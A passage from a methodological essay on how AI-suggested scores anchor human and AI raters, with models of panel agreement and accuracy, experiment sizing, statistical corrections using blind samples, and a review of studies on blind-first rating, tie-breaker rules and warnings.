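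These figures suggest that experience reduces the harm from wrong suggestions, but the reason is less clear. They compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how accurate each group would have been without help. Suppose that, on the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists would have scored 75% alone and the inexperienced ones 50%. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and the experienced group would have been better at reading mammograms but no better at resisting the AI. The groups were also small, averaging nine people each, and the researchers could not assign experience at random.

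Evidence from other professions is no more conclusive. Experience appeared to reduce the influence of the previous year's opinion on auditors, but the study included very few senior auditors. Dong and colleagues' raters missed more than half of the planted errors despite their teaching experience.

The more recent pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2026) found milder deference to AI. The 28 professionals moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates of tumour cells, but seldom abandoned a correct clinical judgement for a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that automation bias was not the main bias in their data. The tasks may partly explain the contrast with the radiologists, since a pathologist who doubts an estimate of 60% can settle on 50%, while a radiologist who doubts a category can adjust only by choosing another one.

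The pathologists were professionals, but they did not know the answers, and their unaided estimates were often far from correct. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier paper, cites research from 2014 that found such estimates inaccurate. If the AI was more accurate, the pathologists were justified in moving their estimates some way towards its own.

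### Experts under time pressure

The insufficient adjustment account predicts that being rushed can affect experts more than novices. Suppose a novice and an expert both start from the earlier score of 8, and each half-point adjustment takes 4 seconds. The novice stops after 8 seconds at 7, the first score she finds plausible, while the expert needs 16 seconds to reach 6, the first score she finds plausible.

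| Time available | Novice's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 seconds | 7 | 7 |
| 12 seconds | 7 | 6.5 |
| 16 seconds | 7 | 6 |

With 8 seconds or less, the expert's knowledge makes no difference because she runs out of time before she can use it. A deadline should therefore harm experts more than novices, unless experts adjust in larger or faster steps.

But an expert may not start from the anchor. She may recognise the kind of answer at once and settle on a 5 before the earlier score has much influence. A deadline would then affect her little, and it might do more harm to a novice who needs time to work out her own view. The two accounts make opposite predictions, so an experiment that varied both expertise and time could help decide between them.

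Such experiments appear to be scarce. Rosbach and colleagues come closest, having tested professionals with and without a countdown and considered their professional experience. They report a small but statistically significant rise in movement towards the AI under the countdown, though both the adjustment and hint accounts predict this. The experiment also had no laypeople, so it can't show whether time pressure narrowed the gap between experts and novices. It is still unclear whether experts anchor and then adjust under time pressure.

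Studies of laypeople can't settle the question either. Röseler and colleagues found no sign that time limits strengthen anchoring, but their participants answered questions about which most people know little. The table shows why this result may not carry over to experts. By 8 seconds, the novice has reached a score she can accept, so more time makes no difference to her, while the expert still has more adjusting to do. The lay studies therefore don't show that specialists can work to tight limits without harm, or that more time will cure their anchoring.

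An expert who has no time to read an answer will presumably also have to guess or rely on the suggestion, although she may need less time than a novice to find the important passage. It is also reasonable to assume that hurried experts can still anchor, because estate agents, judges and radiologists have done so without any imposed deadline, but we cannot infer the size of the effect from studies of lay people.

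Researchers could use Mayer and Rebholz's method to test whether trained people resist anchors by adjusting away from them or by recognising the answer. They could train a random half of their participants, then give a random half of each group a short time limit and vary whether people see a high anchor, a low one or none. If the trained group's advantage disappeared under the short limit, that would support the adjustment account. If the advantage survived, the trained participants would probably be recognising the answer. The same study with safety reviewers would also need items with known answers, so that researchers could distinguish errors from justified shifts towards the anchor.

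## How anchored ratings distort agreement and accuracy

Labelling teams often judge their ratings by how closely raters agree, and judge an AI model by how closely its answers match those ratings. Showing every rater the same suggested score tends to raise both figures, even if the ratings get no more accurate. We can explain this with a simple model of the ratings, in which a suggestion can also make each rater more accurate while making the panel's average less accurate.

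### A model of anchored ratings

Suppose every output has a true score. A rater's own view is the true score plus an error, and different raters make independent errors. The anchor is also the true score plus an error, but all the raters see the same anchor, so they share its error. Each of them gives:

rating = (1 − w) × own view + w × anchor

Here w is the anchor weight. Let T be the variance of the true scores (their average squared distance from the mean), E the variance of a rater's own errors and A the variance of the anchor's errors. If the errors are unrelated to one another and to the true scores, then:

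agreement between two raters = (T + w²A) ÷ (T + w²A + (1 − w)²E)

squared error of a k-rater average = (1 − w)²E ÷ k + w²A

squared disagreement between one rater and the anchor's source = (1 − w)²(E + A)

Agreement here is an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when raters give identical scores. Its numerator includes the variance of the anchor's error as well as that of the true scores, so an error that all the raters share counts as agreement. The table sets all three variances to 1, which makes the anchor as accurate as a rater working alone.

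| | w = 0 | w = 0.17 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| One rater's squared error | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Five-rater average's squared error | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Squared disagreement with the source | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

As the anchor's weight w rises from 0 to 0.5, each rater's error halves, but the error of the five-rater average rises by half, because averaging largely cancels the raters' own mistakes but not the anchor's error, which they all share. At w = 0.5, the anchor alone adds 0.25 to the average's error, so even an unlimited number of anchored raters would do no better than four blind ones.

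Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a general formula for this loss. If judges' errors correlate at ρ, k judges reduce error as much as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the last column of the table, the raters' errors correlate at 0.5, so five raters reduce error as much as 1.7 independent ones. In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges with similar training, whose biases correlate at 0.9, remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their random errors still average out, so the panel's score looks precise but is almost as biased as one member's.

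High agreement therefore can't show that a panel is accurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges, noting that using several judges and reporting their agreement accounts for the differences between them but not for the biases they share.

### The best weight for a rater and for a panel

The weight that gives the smallest error is:

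best w = (E ÷ k) ÷ (E ÷ k + A)

With equal variances, this weight is 0.5 for one rater and 0.17 for a panel of five. For the panel, the anchor is in effect a sixth opinion, as good as each of the other five, so it should get a sixth of the total weight. But a rater who wants her own score to be as accurate as possible should give it half. If all five do so, the anchor makes up half of the panel's average. That average is less accurate than if nobody had seen the anchor, even though each rater chose the best weight for her own score.

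A panel loses accuracy once w exceeds a threshold of twice its best weight. For these five raters, the threshold is 0.33, and it would be higher with a more accurate anchor. If the anchor's error variance were below 0.6 instead of 1, the panel would gain accuracy even at w = 0.5. A strong AI model may well be that accurate on some tasks.

The effect of an anchor also depends on whether the raters' own mistakes are independent. If these errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the raters have all misread the same guideline, the blind five-rater average has an error of 0.60, and an anchor with a weight of 0.5 reduces it to 0.40. Anchoring harms a panel most when the raters would otherwise make different mistakes and the anchor is no better than they are.

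Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' earnings per share. In a 2015 experiment, randomly chosen users saw a page that hid other users' forecasts. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by a user who could see others' forecasts. Individually, those who saw others' forecasts were more accurate, by about a quarter of a cent per share. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 earnings announcements.

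Da and Huang report that a result like this would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A simple binomial test puts the chance of 62 or more wins at about 2%, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The result agrees with their data on 2,127 earlier announcements, where users had chosen whether to look at the forecasts. The average forecast from users who hadn't looked was more accurate 59% of the time. The blind users in the experiment could still see Wall Street's average forecast, so the experiment removed only one anchor.

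They explain the result with an identity that holds for any group:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from the group's average. The group's expected error is the average individual error minus diversity. In the model, this is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 for five blind raters and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for five raters with w = 0.5. Seeing the anchor reduces individual error by 0.5 but diversity by 0.6, so the group's expected error rises by 0.1.

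Da and Huang also tested whether users gave the visible average too much weight for their own accuracy, and found that they gave it too little. Even among users who could see the other forecasts, those above the average tended to be too high and those below it too low, which indicates that they relied too heavily on their own information. Moving further towards the average would have made them individually more accurate, but the movement they did make was enough to make the group's forecast less accurate.

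Shared error can also make people more receptive to one another's mistakes. In the experiment reported in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups whose first estimates were biased in the same direction later made larger errors, and their members gave more weight to their peers' estimates. This is a correlation, because the bias came from the participants rather than from an assigned anchor.

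### Scoring models against anchored ratings

GPT-4's F1 score rose sharply when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The last row of the table explains this rise, because anchoring multiplies disagreement with the anchor's source by (1 − w)², however accurate the source is.

Anchoring also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models are equally accurate and make independent errors, and each has a squared disagreement of 1.2 with the average of five blind raters. If the raters see the first model's scores and give them a weight of 0.5 in their own ratings, the first model's disagreement falls to 0.3 and the second's rises to 1.3. A leaderboard built on those ratings would show the first model well ahead, even though the two are equally accurate.

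Berzak and colleagues found such a gap between their two parsers, which had tied at about 82% against labels people had made from scratch. When people made the labels by correcting the first parser's output, the first parser scored 89.2% and the second 84.9%. When they corrected the second parser's output instead, the second scored 87.9% and the first 84.4%.

Each parser therefore also scored slightly higher against labels made by correcting its rival's output. Berzak and colleagues attribute the gain to features that the parsers' outputs had in common rather than to more accurate reference labels, since judges had preferred the labels made from scratch. Language models with overlapping training data might gain in the same way from labels based on one another's suggestions.

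### Estimating the anchor weight

A team can't estimate w by checking how closely its ratings follow the suggestions it normally shows. Good suggestions and good ratings both correlate with the truth, so they agree even when neither influences the other. If all the variances equal 1, regressing ratings on suggestions gives a slope of 0.5 even for raters who never saw the suggestions.

Randomising the score on the screen solves this problem. Suppose a team shows some raters a suggested score of 2 and others a score of 4, assigned at random for each output. The average rating is 2.9 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. The anchors differ by 2 points and the average ratings differ by 0.6, so w is 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3. This is the anchoring index, calculated with means instead of medians.

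Arbitrary scores will sometimes look absurd beside the output, and raters may distrust them. The team can avoid this by shifting the real suggestion up or down by a small random amount. When Adomavicius and colleagues shifted real predictions by 1.5 points, viewers' ratings moved by 0.26, which implies a weight of 0.17.

The team should also keep a blind arm, a random set of ratings made without a suggestion, as the baseline for each anchor's separate index. The blind arm also provides an agreement figure that suggestions haven't inflated. Collecting more anchored ratings can't replace it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI judges that compare outputs in pairs. An analyst can't separate bias from real quality using the judges' verdicts alone, so the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions. The paper recommends using trusted labels or a paired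 design that allows the two to be separated.

The average weight people give to advice can also hide differences in how they respond to it. Himmelstein (2022) describes Soll and Larrick's finding that these weights typically form three clusters, because some people ignore the advice, others adopt it outright and the rest compromise. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues base a meta-analysis on a model that treats these responses separately.

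An average w of 0.3 can make a panel more or less accurate than a blind one, depending on whether raters sometimes copy the suggestion or always move partway towards it. Suppose raters copy it 30% of the time and ignore it otherwise. If the raters' and anchor's errors have equal variance, each rater's squared error stays at 1.0, since copying replaces her error with the anchor's. The five-rater average has a squared error of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.20 of a blind panel. If every rater moved 30% of the way instead, the panel's squared error would be 0.19, slightly better than blind.

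Teams that collect a blind rating first and a revised one after showing a suggestion can calculate the weight given to the suggestion in each rating, as in the test of susceptibility that Berthet describes. This weight is the change in the rating divided by the gap between the first rating and the suggestion, so it is undefined when the two are equal and erratic when they are close. Rebholz (2023) proposes estimating the weights with a multilevel regression, which analyses all the ratings together and lets the weight vary between people and tasks.

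### How many ratings an experiment needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

ratings per arm = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the team needs about 175 ratings per arm to detect a shift of 0.3 points. That is the expected shift between a blind arm and an arm whose anchor is one point from the raters' usual view, if w is 0.3. With anchors 2 points apart, the expected shift is 0.6 points, and 44 ratings per arm are enough to detect it. Measuring w precisely takes more ratings. With 175 per arm and the same 2-point gap, an estimate of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.4.

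The formula assumes independent ratings, but ratings from the same person are usually correlated. A generous rater who stays in the high-anchor arm, for example, raises its average with every score. If each person gives several ratings, the team should multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of ratings per person and r is the correlation between one person's ratings. With 20 ratings per person and an r of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the 175 ratings in each arm become about 508, which requires 26 people per arm.

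Randomising the anchor separately for every rating is more efficient, because each rater then scores outputs in every arm and their generosity largely cancels out. Raters still differ in how susceptible they are to the anchor. If w varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.2, an estimate from ten raters has a standard error of at least 0.06, however many outputs they score. The analysis should therefore include a random slope, which allows a separate anchor effect for each rater.

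In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten AI judges scored selections that they and other models had made. Allowing the degree of self-preference to differ between judges changed the standard errors but not the average estimates, and no dimension of quality then showed significant self-preference on average.

### What planted errors measure

Some teams test their raters by planting errors in the suggestions they show them, as Dong and colleagues did with EduPanel's scores. The share of planted errors that raters accept directly estimates undercorrection for errors of that kind. It is easy to collect, and the team knows which suggestions are wrong.

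The catch rate, the share of planted wrong scores that raters reject, is a poor measure of anchoring. Suppose an output deserves a 3 and the planted score is 5. A rater with an anchor weight of 0.3 moves 30% of the way from 3 to 5, arrives at 3.6 and enters a 4. The team records a catch because she rejected the 5, even though the suggestion raised her score by a point. And when a rater accepts a planted "safe", the team can't tell whether she would have missed the danger anyway unless it also has the same outputs rated without suggestions.

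The planted errors may also differ from real ones. Beck and colleagues' annotators caught garbled digits far more often than plausible errors, so a team that plants mostly typing mistakes will overestimate how often its raters catch real errors. Planting too many errors of any kind may also make raters more suspicious than they are in normal work.

A rater can also flag a planted error for the wrong reason, perhaps because she disliked an unrelated sentence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers of documents, plans to measure two catch rates, one for all flagged errors and one for only those where the reviewer identifies the actual fault. If the rates differ by more than 10 percentage points, the study will report the gap as catches made for the wrong reason. It will report a non-significant test of deference as "no evidence of deference", never as "the reviewer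 does not defer". The same caution applies to a labelling team whose raters have caught most of 20 planted errors, because that result does not rule out deference.

### How the ends of a scale distort the effect

On a scale from 1 to 5, raters who think an output deserves a 5 can't score it any higher, so anything that makes their scores more erratic will lower the average. For example, if a cluttered screen shifts half of these raters up by one point and the other half down by one point, the first group will still enter 5 and the second will enter 4, so the average will fall from 5 to 4.5. If the clutter includes a low suggested score, the drop looks like anchoring.

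Kapetanovic and colleagues found that most AI judges gave lower scores after a note about an earlier failing score. They checked whether this happened only because scores near the top of the scale had little room to rise. In 60 of the 160 combinations of model and text, the average score without the note was at least 3 and less than 4.5, so it could have risen. The note still lowered scores in this group by 0.23 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.34), so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

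They also found that, before adjustment for model and type of text, the drop grew by 0.21 points for each point closer to the ceiling. Either a ceiling effect or anchoring could explain this. The earlier scores were always below 4, so the texts with the highest scores were also the furthest from the anchor. If a judge moves a fixed fraction w of the way to the anchor, the drop grows by w for each additional point of distance. The slope of 0.21 could be an anchor weight of about 0.2, although the estimate became too imprecise to interpret after the adjustment. An arm with high earlier scores would separate the explanations better, because anchoring would then push scores up wherever there was room.

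The ends of a scale can hide anchoring as well. Suppose a rater considers an answer so harmful that she would give it a 6 if the scale went above 5. A suggested score of 3 with a weight of 0.3 pulls her judgement down to 5.1. The anchor has moved her by almost a point, but she enters a 5, as she would have without it.

A Tobit model can recover some of this hidden movement by treating a 5 as "5 or more" and a 1 as "1 or less". *The As-If Machine* (2026), which studies how personalised AI scenarios affect people's views of policy risks, used the model to check two experiments. In the first, there was no evidence that the ceiling had hidden any movement. In the second, the scenarios raised the share of people choosing the top answer by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit model gave larger effects than ordinary regression. The method assumes a particular distribution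 of views beyond the end of the scale, usually a bell curve.

The limits of a rating scale are especially likely to distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a suggestion raises both novices' and experts' underlying views by half a point. The novices go from 3.0 to 3.5, but the experts start at 4.8 and can only reach the maximum of 5.0, so they appear to anchor less than half as much. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) reports a test on simulated data in which the underlying effects simply added up and the answers were then rounded to whole numbers within the scale's limits. Depending on the setting, the test found at least one artefact of this kind in 18% to 100% of the data sets.

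Raters can also raise the lowest score used in practice by avoiding the bottom of the scale. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, two AI judges scored the same conversations. One rarely gave a 0, so its average for the control conversations was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the other judge. With that judge's scores, 12 of 24 planned comparisons were significant instead of 22, and some effects reversed. The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed, so the researchers rely on the ranking and treat effect sizes as specific to the judge.

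Testing outputs whose blind scores fall near the middle of the scale avoids much of this problem. The team should choose them using a separate set of blind ratings, since outputs that scored in the middle partly by luck tend to score differently next time. It can also compare the share of raters who chose each score instead of comparing averages. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, notes that the difference between two points on an ordered scale isn't well defined, and proposes a method that doesn't depend on it. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, review similar problems with other limited outcomes and recommend models that suit the type of data, such as logit models for categories.

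### Correcting anchored labels with a small blind sample

A team that knows w might try to reverse the anchoring in each rating by calculating (rating − w × anchor) ÷ (1 − w). With w = 0.3 and an anchor of 5, a rating of 3.6 becomes 3.0. This works if every rater moves 30% of the way from their own view to the anchor. But if all the raters' own view is 3, and 30% of them copy the 5 while the rest enter 3, the formula leaves the copied ratings at 5 and changes the independent ones to 2.1. The corrected ratings average 3.0, which is right, but none of them matches the rater's own view.

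A safer method corrects only the average and doesn't need w at all. It is called prediction-powered inference, because researchers developed it for combining a model's predictions with a few trusted labels. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives its plainest form, which for anchored ratings becomes:

corrected average = average of all anchored ratings + average of (blind − anchored) in the blind sample

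Suppose raters who saw suggestions gave 10,000 answers an average harm score of 2.1. The team picks 300 of those answers at random and has other people rate them blind, without seeing the suggestions. On these 300, the blind ratings average 2.6 and the anchored ones 2.2, a difference of 0.4, so the corrected average for the full set is 2.1 + 0.4 = 2.5. The team can correct a model's measured accuracy the same way, by finding how much it drops on the 300 answers when blind labels replace anchored ones and subtracting that drop from the accuracy on the full set.

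Using the 300 blind ratings alone would also give an unbiased average, but a less precise one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the correction that multiplies the anchored ratings by a tuning weight in both parts of the formula. Any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, however biased the anchored ratings are, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the blind ratings alone. The gain may be modest. In the model with equal variances, w = 0.3 and one rating of each kind per answer, the correction would give 300 blind ratings the precision of about 430. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the number of trusted labels, and warns that treating untrusted labels as trusted overstates a planned study's statistical power.

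The method depends on how the team picks the blind sample. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that such corrections need no assumptions about errors in the less trusted labels, but the probability of selecting each item for a trusted label must be known. If a team gives blind ratings only to answers flagged as doubtful, the correction will reflect doubtful answers. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn that when selection depends on the unseen answers themselves, every method gives biased results, even one that uses only the trusted labels. They also found that reusing a model's training data for the correction makes confidence intervals too narrow, so a team that has trained its suggestion model on some blind ratings should collect new ones for the correction.

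When the labels are only "pass" or "fail", the team can describe the distortion with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true passes that reviewers pass, and specificity is the share of true failures that they fail. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which is about AI judges, gives the formula:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

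If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for an old and a new version of a model, the observed improvement equals the true improvement multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so dividing by that figure gives the true improvement. If either rate differs between versions, the comparison can rank them wrongly. In the paper's example, the new version has a true pass rate of 65%, 2 points higher than the old one, but a judge whose sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new version's outputs rates it 0.25 points worse. Anchoring could produce such a difference if reviewers saw suggested verdicts for only one version, so the team needs blind labels for both.

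All these corrections move the results towards what blind raters would have said, which may still be wrong, for example if those raters all misread the guidelines. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes a way to separate shared from private information without trusted labels, by asking people for their own judgement and their estimate of everyone else's average. A shared anchor is one kind of shared information, but raters who don't notice its influence on themselves may not be able to predict its influence on others.

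## Ways to reduce anchoring

The surest way to keep a number from influencing a rater, and the one with the best evidence, is to hide the number until she has recorded her own view. A team can also change the question it asks her, or try to change how she thinks about the number after she sees it. The evidence is weakest for simply warning her about the number.

### Changing what the rater sees

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the timing of an AI's answer affects people's judgements. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony from three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. For each case they also saw a rating, supposedly from an AI system, which matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the last.

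One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the AI's rating hidden. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating and confirming or changing it.

| People who were right | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgement, AI right (both cases) | 63.2% | 35.1% |
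| Confirming or changing the AI's rating, AI wrong | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who had not yet seen the AI's rating were far more accurate than those who had when the AI was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. The last row matters most for designing a rating form. Once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's.

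Of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended up with the AI's wrong answer, 32 ended up with the right one, and the other 32 chose "medium". Many people seem to have treated the AI's rating as a reason to compromise.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used a guilt scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for people who had already seen the AI's rating. When the testimony pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, people who judged first averaged 79.8, compared with 70.8 for the others. When the AI was right, the groups differed by only 2 to 4 points, and neither difference was significant. Hiding good advice therefore did little harm here, but the researchers had chosen testimony that made the verdicts obvious. Good advice would presumably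 help more on harder items.

The benefit of judging first again disappeared once people saw the wrong ratings, and about 30% of each group then got all three of those cases right. Agudo and colleagues cite a contrary result from Green and Chen, whose participants predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's, then revised it, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's first. Still, a team that collects blind ratings should store them where nobody can overwrite them, because a form that keeps only the revised score may lose most of the independent judgement.

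### Combining ratings instead of revising them

A common objection to recording a blind rating is that the rater may then anchor on her own number. The evidence for this is mixed. The peer reviewers who saw a stronger result after submitting their scores revised those scores about as far as they should have. Participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiments, if anything, gave up their first judgements too easily.

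In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that people were much more stubborn. They analysed ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. However, yes-or-no answers hide partial changes of mind. Someone who goes from 90% to 60% sure that a video is genuine still gives the same answer.

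A team can avoid having people adjust an answer too little or too much by not asking them to revise one. Berger and colleagues propose a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie. This amounts to a majority vote of three, but the third vote is collected only when the first two differ.

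Berger and colleagues used the ten datasets to calculate how this rule would have performed with every possible pair of people. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The advantage came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, about twice as often as people who received its advice.

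The rule did worse when the AI was wrong. People who had been right on their own rejected the AI's bad advice 80% of the time, whereas tie-breakers rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time. This is probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. Overall, the rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same, the rule would be more accurate than advice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

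That average may be the wrong guide for a safety audit, where the AI's errors could be rare but very harmful. Under the rule, an answer also gets no further checks when the first person and the AI make the same mistake. An audit team could reduce both risks by requiring a second blind rating for some of the cases where the two agree, and for any case that either the person or the AI rates as dangerous.

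The comparison also favours the rule in one respect, because the rule used more labour. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people who received advice had no second person to help. Nobody has yet run these ten tasks with live tie-breakers, who would know that a case was disputed and might treat it differently.

The rule depends on people being reasonably good at the task. If people and the AI make independent errors, its accuracy is:

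accuracy = both right + (first person right, AI wrong, tie-breaker right) + (first person wrong, AI right, tie-breaker right)

With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, this gives 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. With people who are right 51% of the time and an AI that is right 87% of the time, it gives about 70%, far below the AI alone. The 51% and 87% figures are from a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the only one in which showing people the AI's advice with an explanation sometimes beat the rule.

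A team should use its best people as tie-breakers. Accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher with a strong tie-breaker than when the first person received AI advice, depending on how good the first person was. With a weak tie-breaker, it was 1 to 3 points lower.

For numerical scores, the team can use a weighted average instead of a vote. They collect blind ratings, then average in the suggested score with a weight based on its accuracy. This uses the information in the suggestion without letting it distort the ratings, and everyone can see how much it counted.

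*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can keep first labels blind on a limited budget. The language-learning company Duolingo relabelled short texts in 11 languages according to what they reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. Duolingo started with about 195,000 texts, too many to relabel, so the researchers had a language model label a portion of them. They then picked a smaller set, with about twice as many texts where the model's labels differed from the old ones as texts where they matched.

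One trained annotator per language then labelled this set without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert later checked a random sample, plus selected texts on which the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case was still ambiguous, the annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it.

The model helped mainly by catching omissions. Annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly, but for many attributes they had missed about half of the texts that qualified. That figure probably overstates the problem in the full collection, because the researchers deliberately picked texts with disputed labels.

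Gao and colleagues did not test whether their procedure reduces anchoring. It protects the annotator from anchoring, but the senior expert who reviews a disagreement presumably sees both labels. The rule for ambiguous cases also makes the annotator's label the default, which is sensible if annotators are usually right but gives the first answer extra weight. A second blind label for the disputed texts would avoid this, but it would require another qualified person for each language.

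### Changing what the rater is asked

Auditors can get some of the benefit of a blind rating by writing down what they expect before opening the client's accounts, as Kinney and Uecker suggested after finding anchoring on book values. For example, an auditor might use last year's sales and the industry's growth to predict revenue of £10.4 million, and decide that any difference above £300,000 needs an explanation. If the client's figure is £11.2 million, she has to investigate. If she had seen £11.2 million first, she might have found reasons to expect it. The method works only if she has information that doesn't come from the client. Last year's sales can also act as an anchor.

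Kinney and Uecker also presented a way of judging sample results that reduces the danger of relying too heavily on the sample's error rate. To illustrate the general idea of changing the question, suppose an auditor found 2 errors in 50 transactions. Someone could ask her how surprising that sample would be if the true error rate were 8%, the most the audit can tolerate, instead of asking for the highest plausible rate. At a true rate of 8%, a sample of 50 would contain two or fewer errors about 23% of the time, so the sample is weak evidence that the controls are good enough. The 8% might itself become an anchor, but the decision does depend on that figure.

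Rating AI outputs is different because a blank form can give the rater too little help. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz (2026) accepts that grading before seeing a machine's score removes the anchor, but objects that people are bad at reducing a long answer and a complex rubric to one number. They interpret the rubric differently and overlook relevant details. Dietz also cites research by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade, so a rater's 4 may not mean the same thing on Friday as it did on Monday.

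Averaging blind ratings from several raters is less noisy than relying on a single one, but it costs more and can't correct a misreading that all the raters share. Raters therefore need support that doesn't suggest an answer for the item they are rating, such as clear definitions and a sample answer for each score.

Dietz instead proposes that experts decide what information matters for each request and a language model searches the outputs for it. A chemist could list the six facts that would make an answer about a toxic compound dangerous, and a model could then check which of them appear in each of 200 answers. The chemist never sees a suggested score and doesn't have to read 200 similar answers.

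The proposal moves the judgement to a point where anchoring is less likely, but anchoring can still occur. If the chemist writes her list after reading a few of the model's answers, she may include only the dangers that those answers mention. Dietz's group is also working on tools that match facts already on the list to new answers before an expert reviews them, and the expert may accept a wrong match much as annotators accept a wrong label. The list also can't catch a danger that nobody thought of. A team that uses this method should have the expert write a first version before seeing any outputs, and have someone check a random sample of the answers blind.

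Dietz overstates the case against showing the machine's answer first by writing that Agudo and colleagues found it usually leads to blind agreement. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, only 25 of 150 people agreed with the AI's wrong rating. Most of the harm came from people who moved partway towards that rating, which is harder to notice than blind agreement because the rater appears to be exercising judgement.

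### Warnings, rewards and reasons

Warning people about anchoring is easy but has little effect. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six analysts mark which of 13 topics appeared in school improvement plans from Missouri. The analysts worked on some plans unaided and on others with a language model's suggestions. For a third set, they saw the suggestions with a prominent warning, which included an explanation of anchoring bias and a request to be "extra critical".

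| | Unaided | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the model by about 19 percentage points, and the warning reduced that increase by only 2 points. With six analysts, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but there is no sign of a large one. The analysts were also fastest after the warning, although being more critical would probably have slowed them down. Practice may explain the speed, since according to the paper they did the unaided plans first and the plans with warnings last.

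Akter and colleagues found no significant differences in how often analysts identified each topic, and suggest that anchoring may affect how people work without changing the topics they choose. But analysts can assign a topic to different paragraphs without changing its total, and judging by the agreement figures, this seems to have happened.

Stronger warnings have failed too. In a 1996 experiment, Wilson and colleagues told people about the bias and even which way it would push them, but the effect did not shrink. A warning gives a rater nothing specific to do. She may not notice that the number has influenced her, and if she does, she has to guess by how much.

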